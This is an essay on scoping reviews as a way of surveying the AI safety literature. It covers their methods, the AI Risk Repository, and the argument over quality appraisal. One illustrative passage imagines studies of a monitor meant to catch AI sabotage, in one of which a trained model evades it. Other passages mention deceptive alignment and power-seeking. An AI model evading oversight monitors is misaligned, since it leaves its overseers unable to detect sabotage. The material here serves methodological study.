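# Scoping reviews of the AI safety literature: what broad surveys show and what they leave out

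## What a scoping review is and how it is carried out

A scoping review is a survey of the literature on a broad subject. Reviewers record how they searched, sort what they found, and report what kinds of work exist and where there is little or none. They usually don't judge how well each work's methods support its conclusions (quality appraisal) or combine the findings into an overall conclusion (synthesis). Researchers in health and social care developed the method. It is less clear whether it suits AI safety, because that literature is growing fast, is scattered across journals, preprints, company reports and forums, and comes from people who disagree about basic questions.

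AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, though people disagree about how broadly to define it. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, and it has its own conferences and practices. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

Scoping reviews appeal to a field like AI safety partly because they can include many kinds of sources. *What are scoping reviews?* (Munn, Pollock and colleagues, 2022) formally defines them as mapping the breadth of evidence on a topic, "often irrespective of source", so primary studies, earlier reviews and non-empirical writing can all count. These can include grey literature, which is work published outside journals and books, such as reports, preprints and forum posts.

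Arksey and O'Malley (2005) set out the first framework for scoping reviews in *Scoping studies* and gave four reasons for doing one. A team may want to know the extent, range and nature of the research on a subject, without describing the findings in detail. It may want to decide whether to do a full systematic review, which answers a narrow question by finding, appraising and combining the relevant studies under a fixed protocol. That decision depends on whether any literature exists, whether somebody has already reviewed it, and what the review would cost. A team may also want to summarise findings for policy makers and practitioners who have no time to do it themselves, or to find gaps in the research.

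Arksey and O'Malley were most interested in using scoping reviews to find gaps in research. They pointed out that reviewers who do not assess quality will miss a gap where there are many studies but the studies are poor.

### The stages, through one example

Arksey and O'Malley based their framework on a single review, carried out for a British National Health Service research programme, of services for people who care for someone with mental health problems. The framework has five stages: identifying the research question, identifying relevant studies, selecting studies, charting the data, and collating, summarising and reporting the results. An optional consultation runs alongside these stages. Reviewers should document every step well enough for others to repeat it, and they should expect to redo earlier stages as they learn the literature.

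The question was what could be learned from the existing literature about the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of services to support carers. The team had to decide whether these services included day care for the patient, which also benefits the carer, and which illnesses to count as mental health problems. Arksey and O'Malley advise starting with a wide definition, because too narrow a one excludes relevant work before anyone has seen it. They suggest narrowing it once the size of the literature is clear, since too wide a definition brings in more references than a team can manage. A team reviewing AI safety would have the same difficulty defining "safety".

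An information officer chose the search keywords and ran them through 16 databases, 12 of them on CD-ROM. The team then checked the reference lists of what it had found until no new titles appeared, searched four journals by hand, and asked organisations such as Carers UK and the Mental Health Foundation about unpublished work. It included only studies from January 1985 to October 2001 and excluded those in foreign languages. Arksey and O'Malley acknowledge that they set these limits because time and money were short, and that they may have missed relevant papers. The search found 3,867 references, 3,755 of them from the databases. MEDLINE and EMBASE, the two large medical databases, gave more than 1,500 hits each, while four others gave fewer than ten. Nobody recorded which databases had supplied the studies that ended up in the review, so later teams could not use it to decide where to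 search.

Many of the references were irrelevant, partly because different countries use different words for carers. So after it had begun reading, the team wrote criteria for what to keep, covering the type of study, the type of service, the carers and the people they cared for. Two reviewers then applied the criteria to every citation. They ordered 453 articles through inter-library loans, found another 30 or so locally, read them all in full and kept 204, about one in nineteen of all the references.

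Charting means recording the same kinds of information about every included work on a standard form. Here the form was a spreadsheet with columns for author, year, place, the service and anything the researchers compared it with, the people studied, the aims, the methods, the outcome measures and the important results. The team often could not complete it because the original reports left out information.

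The report on the results had two parts. The first gave counts of the studies by location, group studied, methods and measures. The second described the studies by type of service, with a small summary table for each of the 11 types and a commentary under the same nine headings, from sample sizes to gaps in the research. Sorting the studies was slow because the types overlapped and some reports hardly described the service. Arksey and O'Malley also noticed that this arrangement tended to obscure the researchers' theories, and that they could have organised the review by competing theories instead.

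Consultation is the stage at which people who know the subject, or are affected by it, give their views. The York team consulted national bodies, local managers and practitioners, and carers. These people suggested more references and had a different idea of what makes a service effective. The published studies mostly measured changes in the carer's burden, stress or knowledge, while the people consulted also cared about benefits to the patient and to the family as a whole, the effects of using the service, and the long-term outcome for society. This led the team to question the standard outcome measures, which would have been hard to do from the 204 studies alone because most of them used those measures.

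This work took three full-time staff six months, plus the information officer's time, and Arksey and O'Malley warned funders not to assume the method is quick or cheap.

### How it differs from a systematic review

Arksey and O'Malley set their method against the systematic review at nearly every stage, and the differences follow from the breadth of the question.

| Stage | Scoping review | Systematic review |
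|---|---|---|
| Question | Broad; many study designs may be relevant | Narrow and well defined; suitable designs known in advance |
| Search | All relevant literature, whatever the design; search terms change as reviewers learn the field | Often aimed at particular study designs |
| Selection | By relevance; in the original framework, criteria written after some reading | By criteria set at the outset, with an assessment of quality |
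| Recording | "Charting" of standard items, including context | "Data extraction", sometimes for statistical pooling |
| Reporting | Overview of everything included, by counts and themes | Combined findings from the studies that pass, with a view on the weight of evidence |
| Consultation | Optional, though recommended | Not a defining stage, though useful here too |

A reader would notice the difference in the last stage of the work. The carers review shows how many studies dealt with a given type of service, by what methods and in which countries, but not how strong the case for the service is. Arksey and O'Malley say that because reviewers do not assess the quality of the evidence, they cannot determine whether particular studies provide robust or generalisable findings, and they do not judge the relative weight of evidence for any service or policy. Their template had a heading for evidence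 on effectiveness, but twenty weak studies would take up more room under it than two strong ones, and the method has no step for correcting this.

Arksey and O'Malley name volume as another difficulty. Because a scoping review doesn't exclude studies for poor quality, it takes in a lot of material of many different designs, and the reviewers have to decide how much depth to give up for breadth. They also need the analytic skill to devise a scheme that can describe hundreds of unlike studies. Such a scheme doesn't provide a way to combine findings from different kinds of study, a problem that Arksey and O'Malley left open.

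*Systematic review or scoping review?* (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018) describes a scoping review of the literature on emergency planning. The review found 1,603 relevant sources, most of them on planning and response and fewer on analysing or reducing hazards. It concluded that the body of evidence was large but that its validity and generalisability were as yet largely unknown. An emergency planner could learn from the review which topics had been written about most, but would still have to find out which sources to trust.

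### Later refinements

Arksey and O'Malley asked others to improve the framework, and three rehabilitation researchers, Levac, Colquhoun and O'Brien, proposed improvements in a 2010 paper also titled *Scoping studies*. Each had used the framework for a review of their own. In two of the three reviews, one person had made most of the decisions and had been unsure which studies to include and what to record about them. The three researchers therefore recommend that two reviewers independently screen the abstracts and then the full articles, with a third to settle disagreements. They also recommend that two people separately chart the first five to ten studies and compare the results before going on.

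Levac and colleagues also want consultation to be compulsory, and count it as a sixth stage. Only one of their own reviews, on HIV and rehabilitation, included it. The team presented its early findings to 28 people, including people living with HIV, clinicians and policy makers, and asked what was missing from the published evidence. It then took a draft framework to a second group of 17, some of them new, who helped reduce it to six research priorities. Levac and colleagues concede that their advice rests on their own experience, with reviews of 31 to 146 publications, and that they had not yet tried the full set of recommendations. They are also more critical than Arksey and O'Malley of the original four purposes. They argue that without quality assessment, reviewers may draw false conclusions about gaps and will find it hard to tell whether a systematic review would be worth doing.

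Tricco, Lillie and colleagues (2018) then set a standard for reporting scoping reviews in *PRISMA Extension for Scoping Reviews (PRISMA-ScR)*. They adapted PRISMA, a 27-item checklist for reports of systematic reviews, by polling a panel of experts in three rounds. Thirty-one people completed the first round and 24 completed all three. An item was included if at least 85% of the panel mostly or entirely agreed with it. The resulting checklist has 22 items, 20 essential and two optional. Authors must report, among other things, the full search strategy for at least one database, the number of sources at each stage with the reasons for exclusion, a definition of every variable they charted, and their funding.

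The panel dropped five PRISMA items as irrelevant to scoping reviews, two of them on the risk of bias across studies. The two optional items both concern critical appraisal, also called quality appraisal, which authors report only if they have done it. Tricco and colleagues explain that scoping reviews may include documents, blogs, websites, interviews and opinions, and do not examine the risk of bias in them. The panel also left out consultation, which had caused the disagreement over one item. It decided that consultation was a way of passing on knowledge that could go with any type of review. Levac, Colquhoun and O'Brien, who had wanted to make consultation compulsory, all sat on the project's advisory board, and their names are on the checklist.

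Peters, Marnie and colleagues (2021), in *Scoping reviews*, stress that the PRISMA-ScR checklist covers how to report a review and that authors need separate guidance on how to conduct one. The most detailed guidance is in the manual of JBI, formerly the Joanna Briggs Institute, an Australian organisation for evidence-based health care. Its first guidance used the term "systematic scoping review", but JBI later dropped "systematic", reasoning that every kind of review ought to be systematic.

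*How-to* (Pollock, Evans and colleagues, 2024) sets out the JBI method in nine steps, three of which come before the search begins. In these three, the reviewers define their objectives and questions, match the inclusion criteria to them, and describe in a protocol how they plan to search, select, extract and present the evidence. In the carers review, by contrast, the criteria came after the first reading. According to Peters and colleagues, reviewers may still change the plan along the way, provided that they report the changes. Pollock and colleagues add that one person cannot do a scoping review alone. The team needs experts in the subject, in review methods and in searching. JBI also recommends involving the people who will use the review from start to finish, rather than only consulting them at the end. Appraisal is optional in the JBI method, and Pollock, Peters and colleagues give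 it its own section in the manual's rewritten chapter.

For Munn and colleagues, the most important consideration in choosing between a systematic review and a scoping review is whether the reviewers want to answer a clinically meaningful question or provide evidence for practice. If they do, for example by asking whether a treatment works, or is feasible or appropriate, they should do a systematic review. A scoping review suits a team that wants to identify the types of evidence in a field, clarify concepts, examine how people do research on a topic, list the characteristics of something, prepare for a systematic review or find gaps. The carers review is a borderline case by this rule, because the team asked what was known about effectiveness but did so to find gaps in the evidence.

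Two of these uses look promising for a field whose researchers disagree about its terms. Munn and colleagues mention an example of each, and in neither did the reviewers need to decide which studies were right. One review, on bronchopulmonary dysplasia, a lung disease of premature babies, found that definitions of the disease varied so much that the reviewers called for a common one. The other examined whether researchers had measured the wear of a type of hip replacement in ways similar enough to compare. The methods varied a great deal, and the reviewers recommended standardising them.

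Munn and colleagues also list abuses of the scoping review. Some reviewers choose one to avoid the work of appraisal, or because a very broad question spares them from framing a specific one. Others map a literature when there is no obvious need to. The idea that a scoping review lays the groundwork for a systematic one also seems to have had limited effect on practice. Munn and colleagues cite a survey in which only 12% of scoping reviews contained recommendations for later systematic reviews. Peters and colleagues report that 262 of 494 scoping reviews (53%) were intended for government authorities and policy makers, though the method gives these readers little concrete guidance on what to do.

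### Neighbouring kinds of review

Surveys of AI research go by several other names, and the differences affect what a reader can expect from them.

- A **systematic mapping study**, a term common in software engineering, is a documented search after which the reviewers sort papers into categories and count them. It is close to what Pollock and colleagues call a mapping review, where the categories exist before the reading starts.
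- An **evidence map** is a chart or searchable grid of where studies exist and where they do not, and a scoping review may supply its contents.
- A **narrative survey** is an account by someone who knows the field, who chooses the works largely from that knowledge and usually gives no search that others could repeat.

Scoping reviews are hardest to distinguish from mapping reviews, and Pollock and colleagues acknowledge that some writers use the two terms interchangeably. They separate the two by whether the reviewers only record how often a concept occurs or also describe how people use it. In AI safety, a mapping review might count the papers that mention "alignment", roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A scoping review could also report what the word means in those papers.

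A paper's title is a poor guide to whether it followed a scoping review method. Peters and colleagues found many papers titled "a scoping review" that cited no method and did not appear to follow one. Those papers were in health research, where guidance is easiest to find. For a review of AI safety, it is safer to check whether the methods section gives the search terms, the selection criteria and the number of works excluded.

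The method has nonetheless spread very quickly. *Meta-research on key metrics of preregistered scoping reviews* (Nordmann, Kuhn and Fischer, 2026) reports that PubMed, the main index of medical research, returned over 12,000 hits for scoping reviews in 2024 alone. The paper examines 891 published reviews with plans registered beforehand on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. The average review had six authors, who searched about five databases, found some 6,900 potential sources and kept 93. In 75% of the reviews, the researchers either did no critical appraisal or did not report any. Most of the 891 were about health, and just over half dealt with clinical and patient-centred care. In 2021, Peters and colleagues still listed the method's use outside health care as a subject for further work.

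## The case for surveying AI safety broadly first

Supporters of a broad survey argue that scoping reviews were designed for subjects like AI safety, which is broad and young, includes very different kinds of work, and has no agreed vocabulary. Munn and colleagues recommend scoping reviews for emerging evidence, when it is still unclear which narrower questions a systematic review could usefully answer. Supporters think much of AI safety is still at that stage.

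### How well AI safety fits the method

AI safety is broad. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents, most of them published classifications of AI risk, and sorts them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The risks include unfair discrimination, leaked personal data, cyberattacks, worse jobs, AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and harm to the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. Parts of the subject are broad too. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers only systemic risks, roughly those that affect society as a whole, and still has 13 categories.

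The field is also young. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, describes AI as a relatively young field and this part of it as younger still. All but five of the documents Slattery and colleagues reviewed appeared after 2020. But youth is a weaker argument for a broad survey than it looks, because researchers have already produced dozens of classifications of AI risks in a few years. Supporters can reply that each classification covers only part of the field, since the average one touches 8 of the 24 subdomains and the fullest touches 20.

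The works also differ in kind, so their findings can't be averaged. Some researchers prove mathematically that a control system meets its specification, and others run experiments to see whether a language model helps people plan an attack. Philosophers ask whose values an AI system should follow. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a British government discussion paper, a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and several preprints side by side.

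*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews failures in testing the safety of language models. Its eight bodies of evidence differed so much in their benchmarks, assumptions about attackers, disclosures and theories that the reviewers saw no meaningful way to pool them into one estimate, so they wrote a narrative account. They still followed the PRISMA reporting rules for systematic reviews and prepared materials for appraising the studies. Reviewers therefore have little reason to skip appraisal just because the evidence is too mixed to pool.

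A stronger argument for surveying broadly first is that writers use the same terms in different senses and sometimes leave them undefined. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which means that a model doesn't leak its training data in one document and freedom from government surveillance in another. In 27 of the 74 documents they reviewed, the writers never explicitly defined which type of AI they meant. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, found that writers use "transparency" both for explaining how a model works inside and for a company's openness about what it does.

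This kind of confusion can have practical effects. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of experts on 50 safety practices, in which enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers (26%). When the MIT team tried to sort proposed safety measures, it found that a great many could count as risk management. It warned that an organisation could do nearly anything about AI risks and believe, or claim, that it was managing them.

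### Searching before combining

Reviewers need to know which studies exist on a question before they can combine the findings. Munn and colleagues point out that without a preliminary survey, a team working on an unfamiliar subject may end up with an "empty" systematic review, one for which no suitable studies exist. A survey also helps a team choose its questions. Britain's Department for International Development commissioned a scoping review on people's experiences of microfinance, whose results informed the narrower questions of later systematic reviews. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly intends to follow its 2025 mapping of safety measures, which it calls an "evidence scan", with a systematic review.

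Neil Thompson, who co-authored the Repository, made a similar case in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. He said the team was starting with a comprehensive checklist and would then use it to find shortcomings in how organisations respond. If everyone concentrated on one type of risk and overlooked others of similar importance, Thompson said, that would be something to notice and address. This seems right, but a checklist doesn't show which risks are similarly important, so someone has to judge that separately.

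Supporters also argue that a documented search depends less than a narrative survey on what one group of researchers already reads, which matters more in a divided field. Someone who works on existential risk and someone who works on discrimination would probably write very different overviews of AI safety, but a database search for "AI" and "harm" can return papers from both groups.

Database searches supplied 21 of the 43 documents in the Repository's original review, citation searching supplied 13, and experts suggested 9. Since then the team has relied on recommendations, accepting 31 of the 122 documents that people suggested. Recommendations therefore account for 40 of the 74 documents and database searches for 21, so the Repository's contents now depend more on what the people making recommendations had read than on database searches. However, anyone can work this out because the team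 recorded where the documents came from, whereas few expert overviews would let readers do the same.

A documented search can also show that something is missing. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for people under 18, covered security conferences as well as venues for human-computer interaction and responsible AI. The reviewers found little at the security conferences and reported this shortage as a finding. Readers can check it because the review records where they looked.

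### What Hagendorff's review found

As of December 2026, no review of AI safety as a whole seems to be labelled a scoping review. The nearest is probably *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which maps the field but is presented as a systematic review. Slattery and colleagues also call their work systematic. Evidence of what scoping reviews can do for AI safety therefore comes from those on neighbouring or smaller subjects, and from reviews that do similar work under another name.

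Hagendorff's paper is explicitly a scoping review, on the neighbouring subject of the ethics of generative AI (models that produce text, images, code and the like). Hagendorff searched Google Scholar, the preprint server arXiv and the philosophy index PhilPapers with 29 keywords, taking the first 25 results of each search, and took the first 50 results for each of five prompts to Elicit, an AI-based search engine for papers. This gave 1,674 results, or 1,120 without duplicates, of which 162 met the inclusion criteria. Another 17 documents, all overviews or taxonomies, came from reference lists and from monitoring new publications. Hagendorff then labelled the 179 documents paragraph by paragraph, marking every claim about harms, benefits, values or what people ought to do. Merging similar labels left 378 issues in 19 areas.

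In Hagendorff's scoping review, fairness was by far the most discussed area, safety came second and alignment came ninth. Earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines had found a fairly stable set of principles, such as transparency and accountability. Hagendorff found that the discussion had since moved on to hallucination, copyright and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards), and that writers now paid less attention to accountability. They rarely considered AI agents and almost never considered effects on animals. A reader would struggle to learn any of this from a handful of papers.

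The ranking needs some care to interpret. Hagendorff explains in the journal version that it counts mentions and that one article can contribute several, so a paper that mentions fairness repeatedly moves fairness up the list. The areas also overlap, as safety and alignment do. Hagendorff criticises the literature for dwelling on harms, but concedes in the journal version that the search terms did not include words like "benefit".

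Hagendorff's most interesting result came from tracing some often repeated claims back to their original sources, which scoping reviews don't require. Many papers stated that language models could help people create pathogens, but the claim rested on a handful of experiments, which in Hagendorff's view could not show that the models helped more than a search engine. That judgement concerned the evidence in 2024, and models have become far more capable since, so it is no guide to the risk today. But the example still shows that a topic can become prominent because authors cite one another, which can't be learned from counting mentions.

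In the preprint, Hagendorff writes that the review can identify conflicts between positions but that resolving them is beyond its scope. Hagendorff doesn't quite keep to this, describing existential risk, deceptive alignment (roughly, an AI system that only appears to share its developers' aims) and power-seeking by AI systems as "fictitious threats". Sorting paragraphs by topic can't support that judgment on one of the main disputes in the field. A second reviewer might have objected, but Hagendorff is the only named author, despite the JBI advice against working alone.

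### The AI Risk Repository and its offshoots

Slattery and colleagues registered their plan in April 2024 and searched Scopus, a large index of academic work, and seven preprint servers. They were looking for documents whose main purpose was to classify AI risks across several industries and places. The searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. The team used ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions, to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They screened 7,945 records, left the other 9,343 unscreened, and read 91 documents in full.

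The team tested existing classifications on the data and revised them until they covered all the relevant risks. This produced two schemes. One sorts the risks by type of harm, into the 24 subdomains. The other sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the system's release.

No single classification is complete enough to use as a checklist. When the first version came out, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported that even the most thorough classification left out about 30% of the risks found across all of them. The sorting also shows where writers have focused, with 62% of risks placed after a system's release and only 13% before it. Just 7% of the classifications cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% cover AI welfare.

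Slattery and colleagues decline to say which risks matter most. They did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, and they say the right balance between risks before and after release depends on evidence outside their review. They also acknowledge that having two people extract and code every risk would have reduced the chance of error. The team excluded documents about a single category of risk, so the low percentages describe what general lists of risks cover, not the amount of research. For example, a hundred papers on AI welfare alone would not have changed its 3%.

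The Repository has grown from about 770 categories of risk in 43 documents at its release in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in 74 by December 2025. The MIT AI Risk Repository team's December additions include classifications of the risks from robots and from AI agents that do scientific research. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that MIT researchers and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had used the Repository's categories to sort over 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents. The tool described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* lets a researcher pick a type of risk and see the recorded incidents and governance documents alongside it. People can then compare the risks that lead to incidents with the risks that governments write rules about, which is perhaps the best argument for shared categories.

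The 2025 mapping of safety measures applies the same approach to what organisations could do about the risks. The team extracted 831 measures from 13 documents, including the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California bill, and placed 815 of them in 23 subcategories. Testing and auditing (127) and risk management (125) make up 30% of the total. The documents rarely mention measures to align models with human goals and values, which the team considers fundamentally important for catastrophic risks. For many of the measures, the documents also don't state which risk they are meant to reduce.

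The MIT AI Risk Initiative stresses that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it, and that the counts depend partly on how the team drew its categories. They also depend on which documents the team included. It started from ones it already knew and found others through reference lists and social media, so this mapping lacks the advantage that supporters of documented searches claim over an expert's reading list. The team had planned to leave much of the extraction to AI assistants, but the assistants missed some measures, merged others and made some up, so people had to check the whole database by hand.

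### A scoping review of technical debt

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) followed the PRISMA-ScR checklist in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, though they call the paper a systematic review in the abstract and a scoping review in a table. Technical debt is a software term for the problems that shortcuts and poor design choices cause later. In one of their examples, a bank renames some fields in its transaction records without tracking the change, and its fraud detection model starts to flag honest customers.

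The team searched four databases for peer-reviewed work and narrowed 1,351 results to 60 studies. Two team members independently labelled the problems these studies describe, and the team merged the 101 initial labels into 31 types of debt with seven kinds of root cause. It then linked the types to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns, and collected 34 guidelines for dealing with them. Earlier reviews had covered single types of debt or had included little about safety. An engineer can now look up a familiar type of debt, such as an unused software library, and see which security problems it may lead to.

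Problems with data were the most common type, appearing in 27 of the 60 studies. Tukur and colleagues discuss these counts as a guide to priorities, which the MIT team warned against. They are more careful about the guidelines, which still need testing in companies, and about the rarer types of debt, which they classify only provisionally. They also note that there is no standard way to measure a debt's severity. They mostly use "safety" to mean that a system works reliably without causing unintended harm. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed publications, it covers little of the debate in preprints and on forums.

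### Gaps and research priorities

A critic could accept all these numbers and still object that a list of topics isn't knowledge. An engineer who learns that 45% of studies mention problems with data still doesn't know whether fixing those problems makes a system safer.

Defenders reply that finding gaps and setting research priorities are worthwhile ends in themselves. Khalil, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Scoping reviews and their role in identifying research priorities*, list seven ways scoping reviews help with this. Reviewers can map gaps, sort topics, and record which study designs and outcome measures researchers use, what circumstances affect the results, and which groups the studies neglect. They can also involve the people the research affects and give funders a documented reason to pay for new work.

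Some of the paper's examples show that finding a gap in the literature can be informative. One scoping review examined 22 systematic reviews of digital health technology in Europe and found that none had looked at differences in access by age, gender or education. Another, on gender equity in academic health research, counted 2,996 different outcomes and called for a standard set. As with the hip replacement studies, results reported in so many ways are hard to compare. AI safety has a similar problem when researchers use the same word for different risks.

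A scoping review can supply candidate priorities, but people who know the subject have to choose between them. Khalil and colleagues describe a review that sorted research on emergency care into 14 themes, and say that experts, or patients and clinicians, can then use a formal process to agree on a ranking of such results. Their paper is a commentary based on their own experience, and all of them belong to the JBI scoping review network. They don't test whether priorities chosen in this way lead to better research.

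Reviewers can make a list of problems more useful by recording why each one is still open. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a structured review that does not call itself a scoping review, does this for each stage of managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It distinguishes between problems that lack scientific or technical consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but haven't done it properly. It also names who is best placed to act on each. A funder could use this to tell where more research might help and where a company or regulator needs to act on what people already know.

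## The case that a survey without quality judgements misleads

Most scoping reviewers don't judge the quality of the works they include, so a careful study and a careless one each get one row in the table. Critics think this misleads people in three ways. Readers take the number of papers on a topic as a sign of its importance, or of support for a claim. Reviewers misidentify gaps in the research. And some reviewers make recommendations that their survey can't justify.

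### Ten weak papers and one good one

Suppose a team surveys research on monitoring, in which one AI system watches another for signs of sabotage, and finds eleven papers. In each of the first ten, the researchers wrote 20 acts of sabotage by hand and the monitor caught 18. In the eleventh, the researchers trained a model to get past the monitor and let it try 2,000 times, and the monitor caught 240. A chart of the results would show ten papers in favour of monitoring and one against, and most readers would conclude that monitoring works.

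The ten papers are no evidence of whether the monitor would catch a system that is trying to hide, because none of them tested such a system. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the monitor works against evasion and updates them with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. For each paper, the reader multiplies the odds by the probability of its result if the monitor does work, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. The ten papers would have come out the same either way, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and they stay even. If the factor for the eleventh paper is 1/20, the odds fall to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Another hundred papers with the same design as the first ten would leave it at 5%.

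Counting attempts instead of papers doesn't solve the problem. The monitor caught 420 of the 2,200 attempts across all the papers, or 19%, but that figure combines two different tests and isn't an accurate catch rate for either.

However, ten poor experiments can outweigh one good one if their flaws are independent of each other. Suppose the ten teams had all tested evasion, each badly but with different flaws, and each result deserved a factor of 1.5. Ten of these multiply to about 58, which more than cancels the 1/20 and leaves odds of nearly 3 to 1 that the monitor works. A count of papers doesn't show whether the flaws are independent, so someone has to read the methods to find out.

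In reviews of AI safety, the more common mistake is probably to treat the number of works on a topic as a measure of its importance, as Tukur and colleagues did with their counts of technical debt. Counting citations instead of papers may not be much better. *TastyBench*, an early test of whether language models can recognise good research, measured quality by how quickly a paper gathers citations, and its authors suspect that this measure is flawed. Paper counts are still good evidence of what researchers have been writing about, and a careful reviewer would use them only for that.

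### False gaps

Levac and colleagues warned that reviewers who don't assess quality may be wrong about the nature and extent of gaps. They could miss a gap or see one that isn't there. In the monitoring example, a funder who saw eleven papers under "monitoring" might decide that the topic had enough research and fund something else, although only one team had tested evasion. A reviewer might also see a gap where one good piece of work has settled the question. This could easily happen in AI safety, because some of its results are mathematical proofs and one correct proof is enough to establish a theorem.

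Reviewers often claim research gaps without appraising the quality of the studies they include. Pham, Rajić and colleagues (2014), in *A scoping review of scoping reviews*, examined 344 scoping reviews published between 1999 and October 2012. Reviewers identified research gaps in 267 of these but appraised the quality of the included studies in only 77. So in at least 190 reviews, more than half of the total, they identified gaps without any appraisal. In 55 of the reviews, they listed the lack of appraisal as a limitation, and a few explained that they couldn't identify gaps caused by poor research.

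This criticism doesn't apply when nobody has studied a question, because there is nothing to appraise. The reviewers who found little work at security conferences on young people's safety didn't need to know whether the few papers there were good. If the search was thorough, a reader can therefore trust a reviewer's claim that a topic has no research more than an impression that a topic has plenty.

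### Recommendations that go too far

Gray, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scoping Reviews in Nursing Science*, criticise papers published in their own journal, *Nursing Reports*. The journal published 116 literature reviews between January 2024 and September 2025, and 45 of them were scoping reviews, more than any other type. The median scoping review included 14 studies. Gray and colleagues complain that the reviewers often went beyond describing the literature and made recommendations for policy or clinical practice.

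One of their two examples is a review by Ventura-Silva and colleagues of ten papers on the use of AI in organising nursing care: four surveys, three papers on methods and three earlier reviews. They concluded that AI "should be used as a complement to nursing practice" to support quick and accurate decisions. But surveys and methods papers can't show that nurses make quicker or more accurate decisions with AI, and the value of the earlier reviews depends on the studies they covered. The other example is a review of 19 studies on how nurses and patients talk about sexual health. The reviewers concluded that a particular approach to education and practice "will promote" awareness of norms that exclude people, although nearly all of the studies were surveys or qualitative research.

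Gray and colleagues think such recommendations could expose patients to ineffective or harmful care. They say there are many similar examples in nursing research, but they don't count how many of the 45 reviews overreached, and they concede that confirming the problem might take a further review. The reviews are also larger than the median of 14 suggests. Gray and colleagues compare that median with an average of 118 studies in scoping reviews elsewhere, but their 45 reviews included 1,748 documents in total, an average of 39.

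Quality appraisal would not have fixed the problem with the review of AI in nursing. Even if Ventura-Silva and colleagues had found all four surveys to be excellent, they would still have had no direct test of whether AI helps nurses make decisions. They needed to notice what kinds of study they had and draw a more modest conclusion. Gray and colleagues mostly ask for this sort of restraint. Their journal now tells scoping review authors to avoid the language of effectiveness, and it may reject papers without outside review if they make prescriptive recommendations.

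Reviewers of AI safety will face the same temptation, because governments and companies want advice sooner than researchers can test it. They may also overreach by dismissing a risk, as Hagendorff did with existential risk.

### How often reviewers appraise

Reviewers appraised the included works in 22% of the reviews that Pham and colleagues examined and in 25% of the 891 that Nordmann and colleagues examined twelve years later. In another 27% of the 891, the reviewers said they had not done an appraisal, and in the remaining 48% they didn't mention one. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because Pham and colleagues included reviews from any field, while Nordmann and colleagues included only reviews with registered plans, almost all of them about health. People who register a plan are probably more careful than average, so the rate among scoping reviews in general may be below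 25%.

The rate can be much lower in a single specialty. *Reporting completeness of scoping reviews in orthodontic literature up to 2022* (Mikelis and Koletsi, 2023) found an adequate account of appraisal in only 3 of 40 reviews. In a fourth, the reviewers said they would appraise the evidence but reported nothing further about it.

Reviewers also mean different things by appraisal. In the older sample, some rated each study high, medium or low based on their own impression, while others used published scales. Two teams treated peer review as a sign of good quality. In AI safety, doing so would lower the ratings of many preprints and company reports, whatever their merits. Nordmann and colleagues found 62 different appraisal tools in use, and about three in ten of the teams that appraised studies didn't name their tool.

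Reviewers don't seem to appraise the quality of studies more often when it matters more. The main aim of 253 of the 891 reviews was to assess interventions, for which study quality is important. Yet Nordmann and colleagues found no significant correlation between a review's aim and whether it included an appraisal. They suggest reconsidering the current guidelines, which make appraisal optional, because scoping reviews increasingly inform policy.

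Pham and colleagues defend including all relevant literature regardless of quality, because a scoping review is meant to give an overview. They also accept that some form of appraisal would show where the existing research is poor. Reviewers can appraise a study and still keep it in the review.

### The objection that appraisal penalises conceptual work

Tove Godskesen raises a more serious objection in the 2026 opinion piece *Scoping Reviews Should Describe – Not Score*, which Pär Segerdahl summarises on the Ethics Blog of a Swedish research centre. Godskesen was responding to a proposal that scoping reviewers adopt a common tool for rating the quality of empirical evidence. Such a tool would make reviews more transparent, which Godskesen agrees is important. But scoping reviews also cover theoretical and conceptual work, reports and policy documents, and a tool designed for empirical studies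 can give sound conceptual work a low score because it isn't empirical.

Godskesen worries that readers, peer reviewers and journal editors may take the low score to mean that the work is bad, and come to think less of whole disciplines. A badly conceived experiment could then rank above a perceptive criticism of its assumptions.

AI safety is especially exposed to this problem. Much of the literature consists of definitions, arguments about which values AI systems should follow, and forecasts about systems that don't exist yet. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for example, argues from a series of premises to a conclusion about a future danger. Some of the reviewers in the older sample used the Jadad scale, which awards points to clinical trials for randomisation, blinding and accounting for people who drop out. Carlsmith's report and a mathematical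 proof that a control system is safe would both score zero.

In the monitoring example, an essay written before the eleventh paper appeared could have pointed out that none of the ten teams had tested evasion. That essay would have been the most useful work in the review for anyone worried about evasion, but a tool for rating empirical evidence would have ranked it last.

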